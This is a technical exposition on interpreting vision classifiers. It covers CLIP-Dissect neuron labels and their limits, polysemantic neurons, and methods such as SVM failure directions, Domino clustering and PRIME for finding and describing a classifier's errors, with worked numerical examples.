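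The exact position of the low point is less certain. The two raters put it in block 2 for ResNet-50, while the crowd put it in block 3. The score of 0.410 for block 3 of ResNet-18 comes from 50 neurons, and the crowd's rating for that layer was only slightly lower than for its neighbours. A low score can also mean that a neuron has no simple description, in which case every label would fail.

### A cut-off for neurons without a clear label

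Oikarinen and Weng used the first study to set their SoftWPMI cut-off at 0.16, the lowest value at which the neurons above it had an average human rating of at least 0.75. By this criterion, 77.8% of the neurons in ResNet-50 and 69.7% in ResNet-18 are interpretable. CLIP could not find a simple explanation for the remaining 20 to 30% among the 20,000 common words.

The cut-off separates better labels from worse ones imperfectly. Labels below it had an average rating of 0.53, so many fit at least partly, and labels above it averaged 0.75, so many of those could still be poor. These averages also imply that only about 58% of the rated neurons were above the cut-off. The share is probably higher across whole networks, because the study sampled each layer equally but half or more of the neurons are in the last block.

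A score below 0.16 can have several causes, and the score alone doesn't distinguish them. The neuron may respond to nothing that people would recognise, the right word may be missing from the concept set, or CLIP may not connect the word with the images. One neuron in the first layer of ResNet-152 received the label "music", which seems wrong, but neither MILAN nor the human annotators found a clear concept for that neuron. For a neuron in a specialised classifier, a missing word is the more likely cause, and a better concept set may raise the score.

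### Weaker activations

Even a label that fits a neuron's top ten images may fit few of the others that activate it. Oikarinen and Weng took the most interpretable neurons from two layers of each network and sampled images at random from the top 0.1%, 1% and 5% by activation. The labels mostly matched the images in the top 0.1%, but many images in the top 1% and 5% showed quite different things, only loosely related to the label. Colours were the main exception and stayed recognisable at much lower activations.

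This is partly because ImageNet's validation set has only 50 photographs of each class. A single class can fill the top 0.1% of images, which is 50 photographs, but the top 1% is 500, so at least 450 must show something else. Colour labels fit this larger group better because thousands of photographs contain a lot of red or green.

If the weaker responses had no effect on the classifier, a label could safely ignore them. To find out, Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, set ResNet-50's neurons to zero one at a time and recorded how much the accuracy and the loss changed on each validation image. They then calculated how much of a neuron's total effect came from the images that activated it most:

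| Images included | Share of the neuron's total effect |
|---|---|
| Top 15 (used by MILAN) | 0.26% |
| Top 100 (used by CLIP-Dissect) | 1.5% |
| Top 10% | 31% |
| Top 50% | 77% |

An image in the top 100 contributes over seven times as much to the total as an average image, but 100 images are too few to make up much of it. The measure adds up changes regardless of sign, so tiny effects on thousands of images add up to a large amount. Even so, a label based on 100 images leaves most of what the neuron does unexamined.

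The same paper measured how well a label predicts a neuron's behaviour. SigLIP estimated the probability that each unseen image showed the label's concept, and the researchers correlated these estimates with the neuron's activations. For the last block of ResNet-50, CLIP-Dissect's labels reached an average correlation of 0.19, compared with 0.38 for the weighted sums of concepts that Linear Explanations produces.

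A stricter test replaced the neuron's real activations with the predicted ones and measured how much the classifier's loss changed. A score of 1 means the predictions worked as well as the real activations, and 0 means they worked no better than always using the neuron's average activation. CLIP-Dissect scored 0.02 and the weighted sums 0.07. Some of the shortfall may come from SigLIP's mistakes, but neither kind of description predicted the activations nearly well enough to replace them.

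### "Zebra", "underwater" and the white background

In early layers, CLIP-Dissect often labels a neuron with an object or a scene when the neuron responds to something simpler. Oikarinen and Weng discuss three cases from the first layer of ResNet-152. Two were described earlier: the probable stripe detector labelled "zebra" and the white-background neuron that the method missed. The third is labelled "underwater" but probably detects something closer to blue.

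The "zebra" error comes mainly from matching whole images. The neuron's activation map shows where in the photograph the neuron responds, but CLIP-Dissect reduces the map to a single number and gives CLIP the whole photograph, which contains a zebra. "Stripes" was on the list, and CLIP-Dissect gave that label to a neuron in an early block of ResNet-50. SoftWPMI's penalty for common words may also contribute, since several neurons in an early layer may respond to stripes.

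The label "underwater" is hard to check because pictures that are blue almost everywhere are often taken under water, so the two properties occur together in the neuron's top images. The human annotators made the same mistake. Among the most interpretable neurons of ResNet-50's first block, at least four have the label "snorkeling", while MILAN described some of them as responding to blue or green objects. Cropping doesn't settle such cases. Bai and colleagues describe an early neuron whose crops suggested only "blue" and whose full images suggested "aquatic", and they prefer "aquatic" as the more nuanced answer. To find out which is right, a tester needs new images that have only one of these properties, such as a blue wall and a greenish underwater scene.

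The label for the white-background neuron fails for a different reason. The neuron's top images have no object in common, and Oikarinen and Weng note that CLIP-Dissect is not good at focusing on the background. This probably comes from CLIP's training, since captions for a picture of a kettle on a white background usually describe the kettle.

Someone looking for a classifier's faults can miss an important one by overlooking a neuron that responds to the background. *DiG-IN* (2023), a paper on visualising what classifiers respond to, cites earlier findings that the neurons with the most influence on a decision are often activated by the background instead of the object. One example is a neuron linked to the ImageNet class "prairie chicken", a ground-dwelling bird. When an image generator altered photographs to raise or lower this neuron's activation, dry grass appeared or disappeared. In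 such experiments, the object changed very little, but the classifier's confidence changed greatly.

### Limits that come from CLIP

CLIP-Dissect can only distinguish two phrases if CLIP gives them different scores. CLIP does this for "cube" and "ball", but often fails to for phrases that contain the same words in a different order. Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025), in *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, tested this with computer-generated pictures of two objects, each paired with a correct caption, such as "an orange square and a blue triangle", and one with the colours swapped. CLIP gave the correct caption the higher score in 50 to 56% of cases, depending on the dataset, compared with 50% for guessing. It matches captions to pictures almost like a "bag of words" model, which uses the words in a caption but not how they are combined.

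CLIP's image and text vectors both record which attribute belongs to which object. Koishigarina and colleagues trained linear classifiers to read the colour or other attribute of a given object from either the image vector or the text vector alone. On combinations not seen in training, the classifiers were right 95 to 99% of the time for images and at least 99% for texts. Chance was 25% or less. But the two encoders record these pairings in different ways, so the similarity between an image and a text barely reflects them. Applying a linear map to the text vectors, trained with swapped captions as wrong answers, raised the share of correct matches to between 94 and 97%. Gains on photographs were smaller, with the share rising from 62 to 74% in one test with swapped words.

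Suppose a neuron responds only when an image shows a red cube beside a blue ball. The concept set contains "red cube beside a blue ball" and "blue cube beside a red ball", and the probe set contains pictures of both arrangements. CLIP gives the two phrases almost the same score on every picture, so their columns in the matrix *P* are nearly identical and the choice between them is close to random. Such a label is best read as "red, blue, cube and ball occur together", with the arrangement unconfirmed. Even "red cube" can mislead if the images show several objects, because a blue cube next to a red ball may score nearly as well.

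This problem affects two-word labels and phrases in SemanticLens searches, but not single-word labels. Scoring the label with another CLIP-style model is a weak check, since that model may have the same problem. Showing the target model pictures of both arrangements would test the label directly. If an image generator makes the pictures, someone has to inspect them, because generators also mix up attributes. The linear map might improve the labels too, but Koishigarina and colleagues tested it on matching captions to images, not on neurons. It also made CLIP slightly worse at recognising single objects, which most labels depend on.

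Another limit is that CLIP can match an image to text that doesn't describe its appearance. In *If CLIP Could Talk*, Esfandiarpoor, Menghini and Bach (2024) trained a language model to write descriptions of species, breeds and vehicle models with the highest possible similarity to their photographs, for each of seven CLIP-style models. For OpenAI's CLIP on a set of flower species, 45% of the descriptions carried no useful information about the flower. Of the rest, 64% gave only facts that a picture doesn't show, such as where the plant is native. With these non-visual descriptions, CLIP identified the flowers in 73.5% of photographs, compared with 66.9% with descriptions of their appearance and 63.3% with standard phrases such as "a photo of a …". For birds, descriptions of appearance did better (53.4% to 50.4%), so the effect depends on the subject.

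The descriptions usually also named the species, so the study measures what helps in addition to the name. ChatGPT sorted the descriptions into categories and agreed with the researchers' judgment 86 to 88% of the time. Esfandiarpoor and colleagues did not look at neuron labels. But if CLIP links a photograph to its usual circumstances as well as its contents, a neuron can get a label for something the target model cannot detect. This might explain labels such as "fostering", which CLIP-Dissect gave to a neuron in ResNet-50. The neuron may respond to something the photographs share, perhaps small animals indoors, while the label reflects what people write under such pictures.

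### Neurons with several meanings

Some neurons, called polysemantic, respond strongly to several things that seem unrelated to a human observer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on how networks work internally, attributes this partly to superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons, so several features share one neuron.

*Disentangling Neuron Representations with Concept Vectors* (2023) gives the example of a neuron that responds strongly to both apples and sports scenes. The paper separates the two meanings by describing each as a direction across all 2,048 neurons of the layer. Both directions have a high value for this neuron, but their values differ for some of the others.

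The label CLIP-Dissect gives a neuron with two meanings depends on how the scoring treats images that don't fit. Suppose one of two top images shows an apple and the other a football match. CLIP gives "apple" a probability of 0.5 on the first and 0.001 on the second, and "red" 0.05 on both. Leaving aside the correction for common words, WPMI multiplies the probabilities and gets 0.0005 for "apple" and 0.0025 for "red", so the vaguer word becomes the label. SoftWPMI reduces the penalty for a bad fit, especially for images further down the ranking. With a membership probability of 0.97 for both images, "apple" scores 0.016 and "red" 0.006, so the label is "apple", which leaves out the football match. With 0.998, the label is "red" again. Neither label shows that the neuron has two meanings.

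Other methods face the same choice. *LLM-assisted Concept Discovery* (2024) uses CLIP to select a subset of the top images that resemble each other and labels only those. This gives a clearer label but deliberately leaves out the neuron's other meanings. Describe-and-Dissect tends to give a vaguer label, such as "patterned items" for a neuron that was polysemantic or had no clear meaning. It can also return several labels, dropping any that are too similar to a better one. For one neuron, the labels covered polka dots, metal textures and the fact that the textures were mostly black and white.

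Someone who looks at the top images can at least see a mixture of apples and sport, but can't see a second meaning that appears only at lower activations. In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, Oikarinen and Weng divided the activation range of neurons in ResNet-50's last block into eight equal steps and counted the classes in each. Neuron 136 responded to snow and skiing at its highest activations and to dogs and similar animals at lower ones. The older methods they compared described only the snow. Neuron 140 responded to different kinds of birds at different levels, so "bird" would cover most of its range. To tell these cases apart, a user has to sample images from the whole range before accepting a label.

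### Predicting the class from a neuron's label

The ratings above concern whether labels match images. Oikarinen and Weng also tested whether the labels relate to the classifier's decisions. For each image, they took these steps:

1. Run the image through ResNet-50 and note the predicted class.
2. Find the neuron in the last hidden layer that contributes most to this class, where the contribution is the neuron's activation times its weight for the class.
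3. Take that neuron's label.
4. Guess the class whose name is closest in meaning to the label.

The guess was right for 10.28% of the images with CLIP-Dissect's labels, 3.36% with Network Dissection's and 2.31% with MILAN's. Random guessing among 1,000 classes would be right 0.1% of the time. All three methods described the same neurons, so the difference shows that CLIP-Dissect's labels contain more information about the classes those neurons support.

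Oikarinen and Weng did not expect a high score on this test, because the neuron that contributes most to a class often has a completely different role from the class. "Dry grass" could be the correct label for a neuron that supports "prairie chicken" and still lead to the wrong guess. A wrong label can also pass the test, such as "zebra" for a stripe detector that supports the class "zebra". The score depends on vocabulary too, and Network Dissection lacks words for most ImageNet classes. The 10% result is therefore not the share of labels that are correct, and the test is better for comparing methods than for judging individual labels.

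Deleting neurons gives more direct evidence of their role, and can show that a common label is irrelevant to the task. Bai and colleagues used Describe-and-Dissect on a ResNet-50 that classifies land use in satellite images. It labelled 42% of the neurons in the last block "fishing". Deleting all of them left the accuracy at 95.26%, with no change in any of the ten classes. These neurons probably respond very little to satellite images, and the label may have come from the everyday photographs that were also in the probe set. Deleting the 30% of neurons labelled "pink" or "purple" reduced accuracy to 24.33%. Bai and colleagues conclude that the classifier relies on these colours as a misleading shortcut for several classes. But they don't report what happens when an equal number of other active neurons are deleted, so the drop shows that these neurons matter but doesn't confirm that colour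 is the reason.

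## Finding a classifier's errors and putting them into words

A developer who wants to know where a classifier goes wrong can start from a list of its mistakes on images held out of training. The list may have thousands of entries, many with little in common. Two methods from 2022 use CLIP to look for patterns in such a list and name them. Jain and colleagues search CLIP space for one failure direction per class. *Domino*, by Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, sorts the images into clusters and describes the clusters with the most errors. Both methods need only the images, their true labels and the classifier's predictions, so they also work on a model whose inner layers are inaccessible.

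### Fitting a failure direction

Jain and colleagues proceed as follows:

1. Run the held-out images through the target model and mark each one +1 if the prediction is right and −1 if it is wrong.
2. Compute CLIP's vector for each image, standardise its coordinates and scale it to length 1.
3. For each class, fit a linear support vector machine (SVM) that predicts the marks from the CLIP vectors.
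4. Take the vector perpendicular to the SVM's boundary as the failure direction.
5. Check how well the SVM predicts the marks of images left out of the fit.
6. Compare the failure direction with the vectors of candidate captions.

Training images would not do for the first step, because a classifier often makes almost no mistakes on them.

A linear SVM separates two kinds of points with a flat boundary. With *x<sub>i</sub>* for the CLIP vector of image *i* and *y<sub>i</sub>* for its mark, it finds the vector *w* and the number *b* that minimise

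$$\frac{1}{2}\|w\|^2 + C\sum_i \max\big(0,\; 1 - y_i(w \cdot x_i + b)\big)$$

The sum penalises images that fall on the wrong side of the boundary or too close to it. The first term keeps *w* short, which corresponds to a wide gap between mistakes and correct predictions, and *C* balances the two aims. Since mistakes are usually rarer, Jain and colleagues give the two kinds equal total weight.

Each image then has a decision value, *h*(*x*) = *w* · *x* + *b*. The SVM predicts that the classifier will be right if this value is positive and wrong if it is negative. The failure direction *w* therefore points towards the easy images and −*w* towards the hard ones. The images with the lowest decision values are used as examples of the error.

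Each class needs its own SVM because the same property can help in one class and hurt in another. For example, the age classifier from the CelebA experiment recognised 54% of old women and 90% of old men, but 92% of young women and 57% of young men. On a set balanced across age and gender, its accuracy would be about 73% for women and 74% for men. A single SVM for both classes would therefore find almost no connection between gender and mistakes, while an SVM for the class "old" finds a strong one.

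### The cross-validation score

An SVM returns a direction even if the errors have no pattern. The CLIP model in these experiments outputs 512-dimensional vectors, and in that many dimensions a flat boundary can usually separate a few hundred images no matter how they are labeled. Good performance on the images used for fitting is therefore weak evidence that the errors have a pattern.

Jain and colleagues use cross-validation instead. They split the held-out images in two, fit the SVM on one half, test it on the other and then swap the halves. They score the SVM by its balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of correct predictions it identifies and the share of mistakes it identifies. Suppose a classifier is right on 90 of 100 images. An SVM that labels the classifier as right every time has an accuracy of 90%, but a balanced accuracy of only 50%, because it identifies all the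 correct predictions and none of the mistakes. A score near 50% means that the SVM has found no pattern.

To test the score, Jain and colleagues varied the strength of the link between age and gender in CelebA. They raised the ratio of old men to young men, and of young women to old women, from 1 to 8 in the training set, and the score rose with it. The score also rose in CIFAR-100 as they removed more training images of one subclass, and classes with a higher score tended to have more of their errors in that subclass.

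A high score is good evidence that many of the errors share something that CLIP's vectors record, though it doesn't confirm the caption. A low score is harder to interpret, because the errors may be unrelated, CLIP's vectors may not record what they share, or the errors may follow several patterns that one flat boundary can't separate.

### Why CLIP space and not the classifier's own

Jain and colleagues avoided the classifier's own features because the classifier may have memorised its training images. To test this, they repeated the CelebA experiment with features from the age classifier's last hidden layer. The SVM's ranking of the images closely followed the classifier's confidence, so the ranking added little information. The SVM also predicted that the classifier would label every training image correctly, including images from the groups on which the classifier did badly.

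Features from Inception V3, another ImageNet classifier trained without text, were only slightly worse than CLIP's at finding the hard groups. Finding the errors apparently depends on using features from a model trained on other data. CLIP's text encoder is essential only for writing the caption.

Eyuboglu and colleagues found much the same with clusters. On trained image classifiers, CLIP's vectors did no better than those of BiT, a large vision model trained without captions, but both beat the classifier's own features by nearly 15 percentage points. The difference was much smaller when the classifier relied on a shortcut such as gender, because its own features then encode the shortcut. CLIP has remained the usual choice, and *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) uses the same CLIP model as Jain and colleagues in its main experiments.

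### The caption score

A caption such as "a photo of a woman" has a vector in CLIP space too, but much of that vector only reflects that the caption describes a photo of a person. Jain and colleagues remove this part with a generic caption that fits every image in the class, such as "a photo of a person". With *r* for its vector and *c* for the candidate's, the score is

$$\text{score}(c) = w \cdot \frac{c - r}{\|c - r\|}$$

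The difference *c* − *r* represents what the candidate adds to the generic caption. The lowest score names the hard side and the highest the easy side. (One formula in the paper's appendix picks the highest score for the errors, which contradicts the main text and the signs defined above. The SVM's constant *b* is the same for all captions and doesn't affect their order.)

Suppose CLIP space has three dimensions, with *r* = (1, 0, 0) and *w* = (0.1, 0.99, 0):

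| Caption | *c* | *c* − *r*, scaled to length 1 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| woman | (0.8, −0.6, 0) | (−0.32, −0.95, 0) | −0.97 |
| man | (0.8, 0.6, 0) | (−0.32, 0.95, 0) | 0.91 |
| hat | (0.8, 0, 0.6) | (−0.32, 0, 0.95) | −0.03 |

"Woman" has the lowest score, so it describes the images the classifier tends to get wrong. "Man" describes those it tends to get right, and "hat" is almost unrelated to the errors.

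Subtracting *r* lowers every caption's product with *w* by the same amount, here 0.1, so the order of the captions can change only when the difference is scaled to length 1. Suppose "earrings" has the vector (0.96, −0.28, 0), which is much closer to the generic caption than "woman" is. Its plain product with *w* is −0.18, compared with −0.51 for "woman". After subtraction and scaling, "earrings" scores −0.99 and ranks just ahead of "woman". A minor detail can rank first because the score measures how closely the direction of a caption's addition matches the failure direction, regardless of the addition's size.

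The method also depends on someone writing suitable candidate captions. Jain and colleagues warn that nonsensical captions may have no meaningful vector, and that an SVM fitted to images of one class may give arbitrary values to captions about something else. They built their captions by combining short lists of adjectives, nouns and phrases. For CelebA, this gave about 300 captions, from "a photo of a person" to combinations of age, gender and a facial feature.

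### CelebA: a shortcut planted in the training data

In the main CelebA experiment, the training set contained 24,812 each of old men and young women, but only 6,203 each of old women and young men. The held-out set for the SVMs had 1,795 faces from each of the four groups. For the final test, Jain and colleagues used CelebA's own test images.

Old women and young men made up 33% of the data but 89% of the images that the SVMs flagged as likely errors. The classifier's accuracy on the four groups implies that only about 70% of its real errors came from these two groups. The SVMs selected a more uniform set of images than the errors themselves because a flat boundary cannot fit most one-off mistakes, such as those caused by a blurred face or a wrong label.

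The SVMs also picked out the two groups more consistently than four other methods, including Domino and sorting the images by the classifier's confidence. The balanced held-out set made the task easier, and a developer who doesn't know about the problem can't balance the data for it. But the SVMs still found the gender pattern and beat sorting by confidence when the held-out set had the same imbalance as the training set. They also found the pattern in the original CelebA data, where women make up 39.5% of the old faces but 55.0% of the errors on old faces.

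The captions were less accurate. For the class "young", the three lowest-scoring captions all described a man, with no beard, a slightly open mouth or a smile. For the class "old", the lowest-scoring caption was "a photo of a young woman who has an oval face", followed by captions about a young woman with heavy make-up and one with brown hair. All six captions name the right gender, but those for the old faces say "young", although "old woman" was among the candidates.

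This is probably because the failure direction includes everything that separates the right predictions from the wrong ones. An old person who looks young is easy to misclassify, whatever their gender, so "young" and "woman" both point towards the errors. The caption only makes sense as a comparison, since it doesn't literally describe any image in the class. It means that the old faces the classifier gets wrong look more like young women than the ones it gets right do.

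### CIFAR-100: a subclass with too few examples

A classifier can also do badly on a group because it has seen few examples of it. CIFAR-100 has 20 superclasses of five subclasses each, such as "aquatic mammals", which includes beavers and dolphins. Jain and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise the superclasses after removing 75% of the training images of one subclass in each, such as beavers. The candidate captions for a superclass were the names of its five subclasses.

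The rare subclass had the lowest score in 80% of the superclasses and was among the lowest two in 95%. With five candidates, guessing would give 20% and 40%. Results would probably be worse in practice, because a developer would not have a list of five captions that is certain to contain the right one. Jain and colleagues also removed images from the subclass that a classifier trained on the full data already did worst on, so the weakness they created added to an existing one.

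### Domino: clusters of similar images with similar errors

Domino also begins with CLIP's vectors, but then groups the images with a mixture model. This assumes that each image belongs to one of several hidden clusters, and that each cluster has its own typical region of CLIP space, its own mix of true labels and its own mix of predictions. With *z<sub>i</sub>* for an image's CLIP vector, *y<sub>i</sub>* for its label and *ŷ<sub>i</sub>* for the prediction, fitting the model means choosing the clusters *S<sub>j</sub>* that maximise

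$$\sum_{i} \log \sum_{j} P(S_j)\; P(z_i \mid S_j)\; P(y_i \mid S_j)^{\gamma}\; P(\hat{y}_i \mid S_j)^{\gamma}$$

The model treats *P*(*z<sub>i</sub>* | *S<sub>j</sub>*) as a bell curve in many dimensions. The exponent γ controls how much the labels and predictions count relative to the picture. With γ = 0, the model clusters pictures by appearance alone. Eyuboglu and colleagues set γ to 10.

Suppose a bird detector wrongly reports a bird in a photograph of an empty sky. Two equally large clusters contain no real birds, but the detector reports one in 10% of the landscapes in cluster A and 20% of the skies in cluster B. If the photograph's CLIP vector fits cluster A three times as well as cluster B, the probability that it belongs to A is 75% based on appearance alone. With γ = 1, the weights are 3 × 0.1 for A and 1 × 0.2 for B, so the probability of A falls to 60%. With γ = 10, they are 3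 × 0.1<sup>10</sup> and 0.2<sup>10</sup>, and the probability of B is more than 99%. A high γ produces clusters with a uniform type of error, but the images in them may look less alike. Eyuboglu and colleagues advise lowering γ when the clusters seem incoherent and raising it when they contain few errors.

The full procedure is:

1. Compute CLIP's vectors and, if they have more than 256 coordinates, compress them to 128.
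2. Start with 25 clusters that each consist almost entirely of one combination of true label and prediction, such as "no bird, predicted bird".
3. Adjust these 25 clusters step by step to improve the fit.
4. Keep the clusters in which the mix of predictions differs most from the mix of true labels.
5. Choose a phrase for each of these.

The comparison in the fourth step would miss a cluster with equal numbers of false alarms and missed birds, because the two kinds of error cancel out. The starting clusters and the high γ make such mixtures less likely.

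In the last step, Domino averages the CLIP vectors of the images in the cluster, giving more weight to images that clearly belong to it. It then subtracts the average vector of all images in the class most common in the cluster, and captions the cluster with the phrase whose vector has the highest dot product with the result. Using the vectors from the earlier table, suppose the average of a cluster of old faces is (0.9, −0.2, 0) and the average of all old faces is (0.9, 0.3, 0). Without the subtraction, the dot products would be 0.90 for "person", 0.84 for "woman" and 0.60 for "man", so the caption would be "person". Subtracting gives (0, −0.5, 0), which changes the dot products to 0 for "person", 0.30 for "woman" and −0.30 for "man", so the caption is "woman".

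Domino's lists of phrases are much longer than those of Jain and colleagues. For ImageNet, Eyuboglu and colleagues put each of the 10,000 most frequent words in English Wikipedia into the template "a photo of …". For CelebA, they wrote thirty templates, used a language model to fill in the blanks and kept the 10,000 most natural phrases.

### A benchmark of planted slices

Before Domino, developers of such methods mostly showed a few groups that looked convincing. Eyuboglu and colleagues built a benchmark of 1,235 cases, each with a dataset, a classifier trained on it and a known error slice on which the classifier's accuracy was at least ten percentage points lower. Of these cases, 984 used photographs from CelebA and ImageNet, 221 used chest X-rays and 30 used recordings of brain activity. They planted three types of slice:

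- **Rare slices:** a subclass makes up only 1 to 10% of its class in the training data.
- **Correlation slices:** the class tends to occur together with something else, such as birds with sky, and the classifier fails where the link is broken.
- **Noisy-label slices:** up to 30% of the training labels in a subclass are wrong.

The main measure is precision-at-10, the share of a discovered group's ten most typical images that belong to the planted slice. Each slice is scored by its best-matching group and counts as found if that score passes a threshold. Domino found 36% of the planted slices, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods.

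Some of these misses may not be real failures of Domino, because a trained classifier can have weaknesses that nobody planted, and a method gets no credit for finding those. Eyuboglu and colleagues therefore also simulated classifiers that made many errors in the planted slice and random ones elsewhere. Results were often better on these, and CLIP's vectors, with a precision of 0.57, now beat BiT's by 9 points. About four of the ten most typical images were still outside the planted slice.

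The mixture model helped most with rare and noisy-label slices. On photographs, its precision on these slices was 0.64, about twice that of the next-best way of grouping the same CLIP vectors. On correlation slices, it did worse than a method that sorts the images by true label and prediction, without clustering. If a classifier has learned to use the sky as a sign of birds, most of its false alarms will already be images of sky. The CelebA experiment by Jain and colleagues is a similar case. When a shortcut is suspected, it makes sense to look through the plain list of false alarms and misses before running anything more complicated.

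Eyuboglu and colleagues also checked how often Domino's phrases included the planted slice's name or a synonym, using the photographs only:

| Type of slice | Name ranked first | Name in the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Rare | 34.7% | 57.4% |
| Correlation | 41.0% | 55.4% |
| Noisy labels | 39.0% | 48.7% |

These rates are lower than the 80% that Jain and colleagues report for CIFAR-100, but Domino chose from thousands of phrases instead of five. Many of the correct phrases also ranked near the top, so a user should read the first ten, not only the first.

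### One direction per class or many clusters

Jain and colleagues acknowledge that when a class has several weaknesses, their method finds only the most prominent one, and that Domino can more easily tell them apart. How their method's single direction fails depends on where the weaknesses lie in CLIP space.

If two groups of errors lie on opposite sides of the other images, no flat boundary can separate both groups from the rest. This might happen with a cat classifier that fails on very dark and very pale cats. The cross-validation score would then be low, even though both patterns are real.

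If two groups of errors lie on roughly the same side, the SVM returns a direction between them. Suppose a classifier fails on women without hats and on men with hats, and the failure direction is (0, 0.71, −0.71). The earlier vectors for "woman" and "hat" both score −0.67. The caption "woman in a hat", with the vector (0.53, −0.6, 0.6), scores −0.85 and is chosen, even though there may be no women in hats among the errors. Checking the images with the lowest decision values would reveal this, but the caption alone wouldn't.

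Clusters don't reliably keep the two groups apart, though in principle they can. *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* (2022) tested several methods on simple artificial pictures with planted weaknesses, and found that the results depended on how many weaknesses there were and how narrowly each was defined. *Error Discovery by Clustering Influence Embeddings* (2023) summarizes that work as showing that existing methods struggled when a model had several weaknesses at once.

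Clusters also depend more on distances in CLIP space. *PRIME* (Rezaei, Saberi and colleagues, 2023) examined these distances for CelebA, where each face has labels for 40 attributes. Two faces that shared at least five attributes were further apart than two random faces in 34% of cases, and two that shared at least seven were further apart in 25%. A cluster around old women will therefore leave out some old women and include other nearby faces.

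Rezaei and colleagues also use this as an argument against directions, but it is weaker in that case. The distance between two images depends on every property that CLIP records, including pose, background and lighting. A direction only has to separate the images along one line, and differences at right angles to that line don't affect the separation. The attributes they counted could therefore be easy to detect along a line even if the images that share them are scattered.

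For a class with few errors, an SVM is also safer than clustering, because it estimates one direction from all the errors, while 25 clusters divide them into small groups. According to *Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models* (Gao, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022), earlier work found that clusters can form around a few chance mistakes, especially when the test set is small or the classifier is nearly perfect. New images that match such a cluster's caption cause no more errors than usual. Clusters are more useful when a class has many errors and the cross-validation score is low.

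### Captioning a direction and captioning a mean

Jain and colleagues say their caption score improves on choosing the phrase nearest to the mean of a group of hard images. That mean, like SemanticLens's average of exemplars, also includes whatever the images happen to share. Their method instead finds a direction by comparing the errors with the correct predictions, so anything common to both has little influence.

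Domino, however, does not use a plain mean, because it subtracts the average of the class. Suppose a cluster contained all the errors in a class and nothing else. With *m*<sub>wrong</sub> and *m*<sub>right</sub> for the average vectors of the errors and the correct predictions, and *p* for the share of errors, the class average is *p m*<sub>wrong</sub> + (1 − *p*) *m*<sub>right</sub>. Subtracting it gives

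$$m_{\text{wrong}} - \big(p\,m_{\text{wrong}} + (1-p)\,m_{\text{right}}\big) = (1-p)\,(m_{\text{wrong}} - m_{\text{right}})$$

This vector points from the average correct image to the average error, so it is a simple failure direction. The SVM's direction is more refined because it depends mainly on the images near the boundary, but the two methods are more alike at this step than Jain and colleagues suggest.

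Jain and colleagues did compare the captions directly, by running Domino with two clusters on the CelebA experiment. Domino's best phrases were about "her debut album" and the stars Carole Lombard and Tina Turner for one cluster, and about a compelling, a satisfied and a hungry man for the other. Both methods had evidently found gender, but Domino described it in odd, overly specific phrases. Jain and colleagues attribute this to Domino choosing the phrase closest to the mean. The phrase lists are at least as likely a cause, since Domino could choose from thousands of machine-written phrases, while their own list had about 300 plain descriptions and didn't include Lombard. A fair test of the two scores would give both methods the same list.

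Long lists can produce nonsense. *HiBug2* (2025) gives "a photo of skiing at sandal" as an example of the contradictory captions that come from finding groups first and describing them afterwards. Newer methods don't use a list. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) subtracts each class's average from its images before clustering them, so the clusters depend less on the main object and more on its surroundings. It then shows a collage from each cluster to a vision-language model, which describes it in five words, ordered from most to least important. These words describe what the images in the collage share, but the method doesn't compare them with images the classifier gets right.

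### Starting from the words

PRIME, the method of Rezaei and colleagues, reverses the order. A tagging model first lists what each image shows, such as "black", "branch" or "snow". The program then tries combinations of up to four tags within each class and reports a combination if it meets three conditions:

- Enough images have all the tags, for example at least 30.
- The accuracy on these images is well below the class average, for example by 30 percentage points.
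- Every tag is necessary, so that removing any of them gives a clearly easier group.

For a classifier of 17 kinds of animals, PRIME found that accuracy on apes fell from 86% overall to 42% when a black ape was hanging from a branch. On new images, accuracy was 41% when all three tags (black, hanging and branch) were required, 55 to 56% with any two, and 69 to 73% with only one. Unlike the caption of a failure direction or a cluster, each PRIME description comes with a definite set of images and the classifier's accuracy on them.

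PRIME's descriptions also fitted their images better than Domino's when Rezaei and colleagues scored both with CLIP-style models. The average similarity between descriptions and images favours PRIME somewhat, because its descriptions include the class name, while Domino subtracts the class before choosing a phrase. But PRIME also did better at separating the images in a group from other images of the same class, where the class name gives no advantage. Rezaei and colleagues could not run Jain and colleagues' method on many datasets, because it needs a new set of candidate captions for each.

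PRIME can only find errors that its tagging model has words for. A pattern such as poor lighting or an unusual angle may never appear as a tag, whereas an SVM or clustering can still group the images, which a person can then describe. The tags can also be ambiguous. For example, "white" may refer to the fox or to something behind it.

### What people make of the groups

If the caption is poor, a developer can look at the images and write a better one. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, tested how well this works with 15 participants and a model that detects objects in everyday photographs. The participants saw groups of images from Domino, a method called PlaneSpot or a random selection of errors, and wrote 180 hypotheses about where the model did badly. For each hypothesis, the researchers collected up to 40 matching images and measured the model's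 accuracy on them.

People formed correct hypotheses more often with groups from Domino or PlaneSpot than with random errors. But people often drew different conclusions from the same group, and hypotheses that fitted more of a group's images were not significantly more likely to be true. For example, if 18 of the 20 stop signs that a model missed are in snow, the snow may be the cause. But the photographs may also come from a region where most stop signs are in snow, and the model may miss the others just as often.

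AdaVision, a tool by Gao and colleagues, lets people direct the search from the start. A user types a description such as "stop sign", CLIP retrieves matching photographs from a collection of five billion, and the user marks some of the model's outputs as right or wrong. The tool then looks for more images like the failures, and the user refines the description. The groups of images found with AdaVision had two to three times the failure rate of those found with Domino. Part of the difference may come from AdaVision's far larger supply of images, since Domino can only group the errors in the test set it is given.

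## Testing an error description and using it to repair the classifier

Researchers know the right description of a classifier's flaw in advance only when they planted the flaw themselves. For an ordinary classifier, a description such as "white cats on grass" is a hypothesis until someone checks that the classifier does worse on such cats than on other cats.

### Errors in ordinary datasets

Jain and colleagues also looked for failure directions in three datasets where they had not planted any failures. The first was CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. A ResNet-18 trained in the usual way classifies 93% of them correctly, which leaves few errors to study, so they trained a weaker one on a fifth of the data, and its accuracy was 79%. They made 99 captions for cats by combining nine choices of colour with eleven settings. White cats on grass came out as hard to classify and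 brown cats as easy. Black dogs came out as hard, and white or brown dogs indoors as easy.

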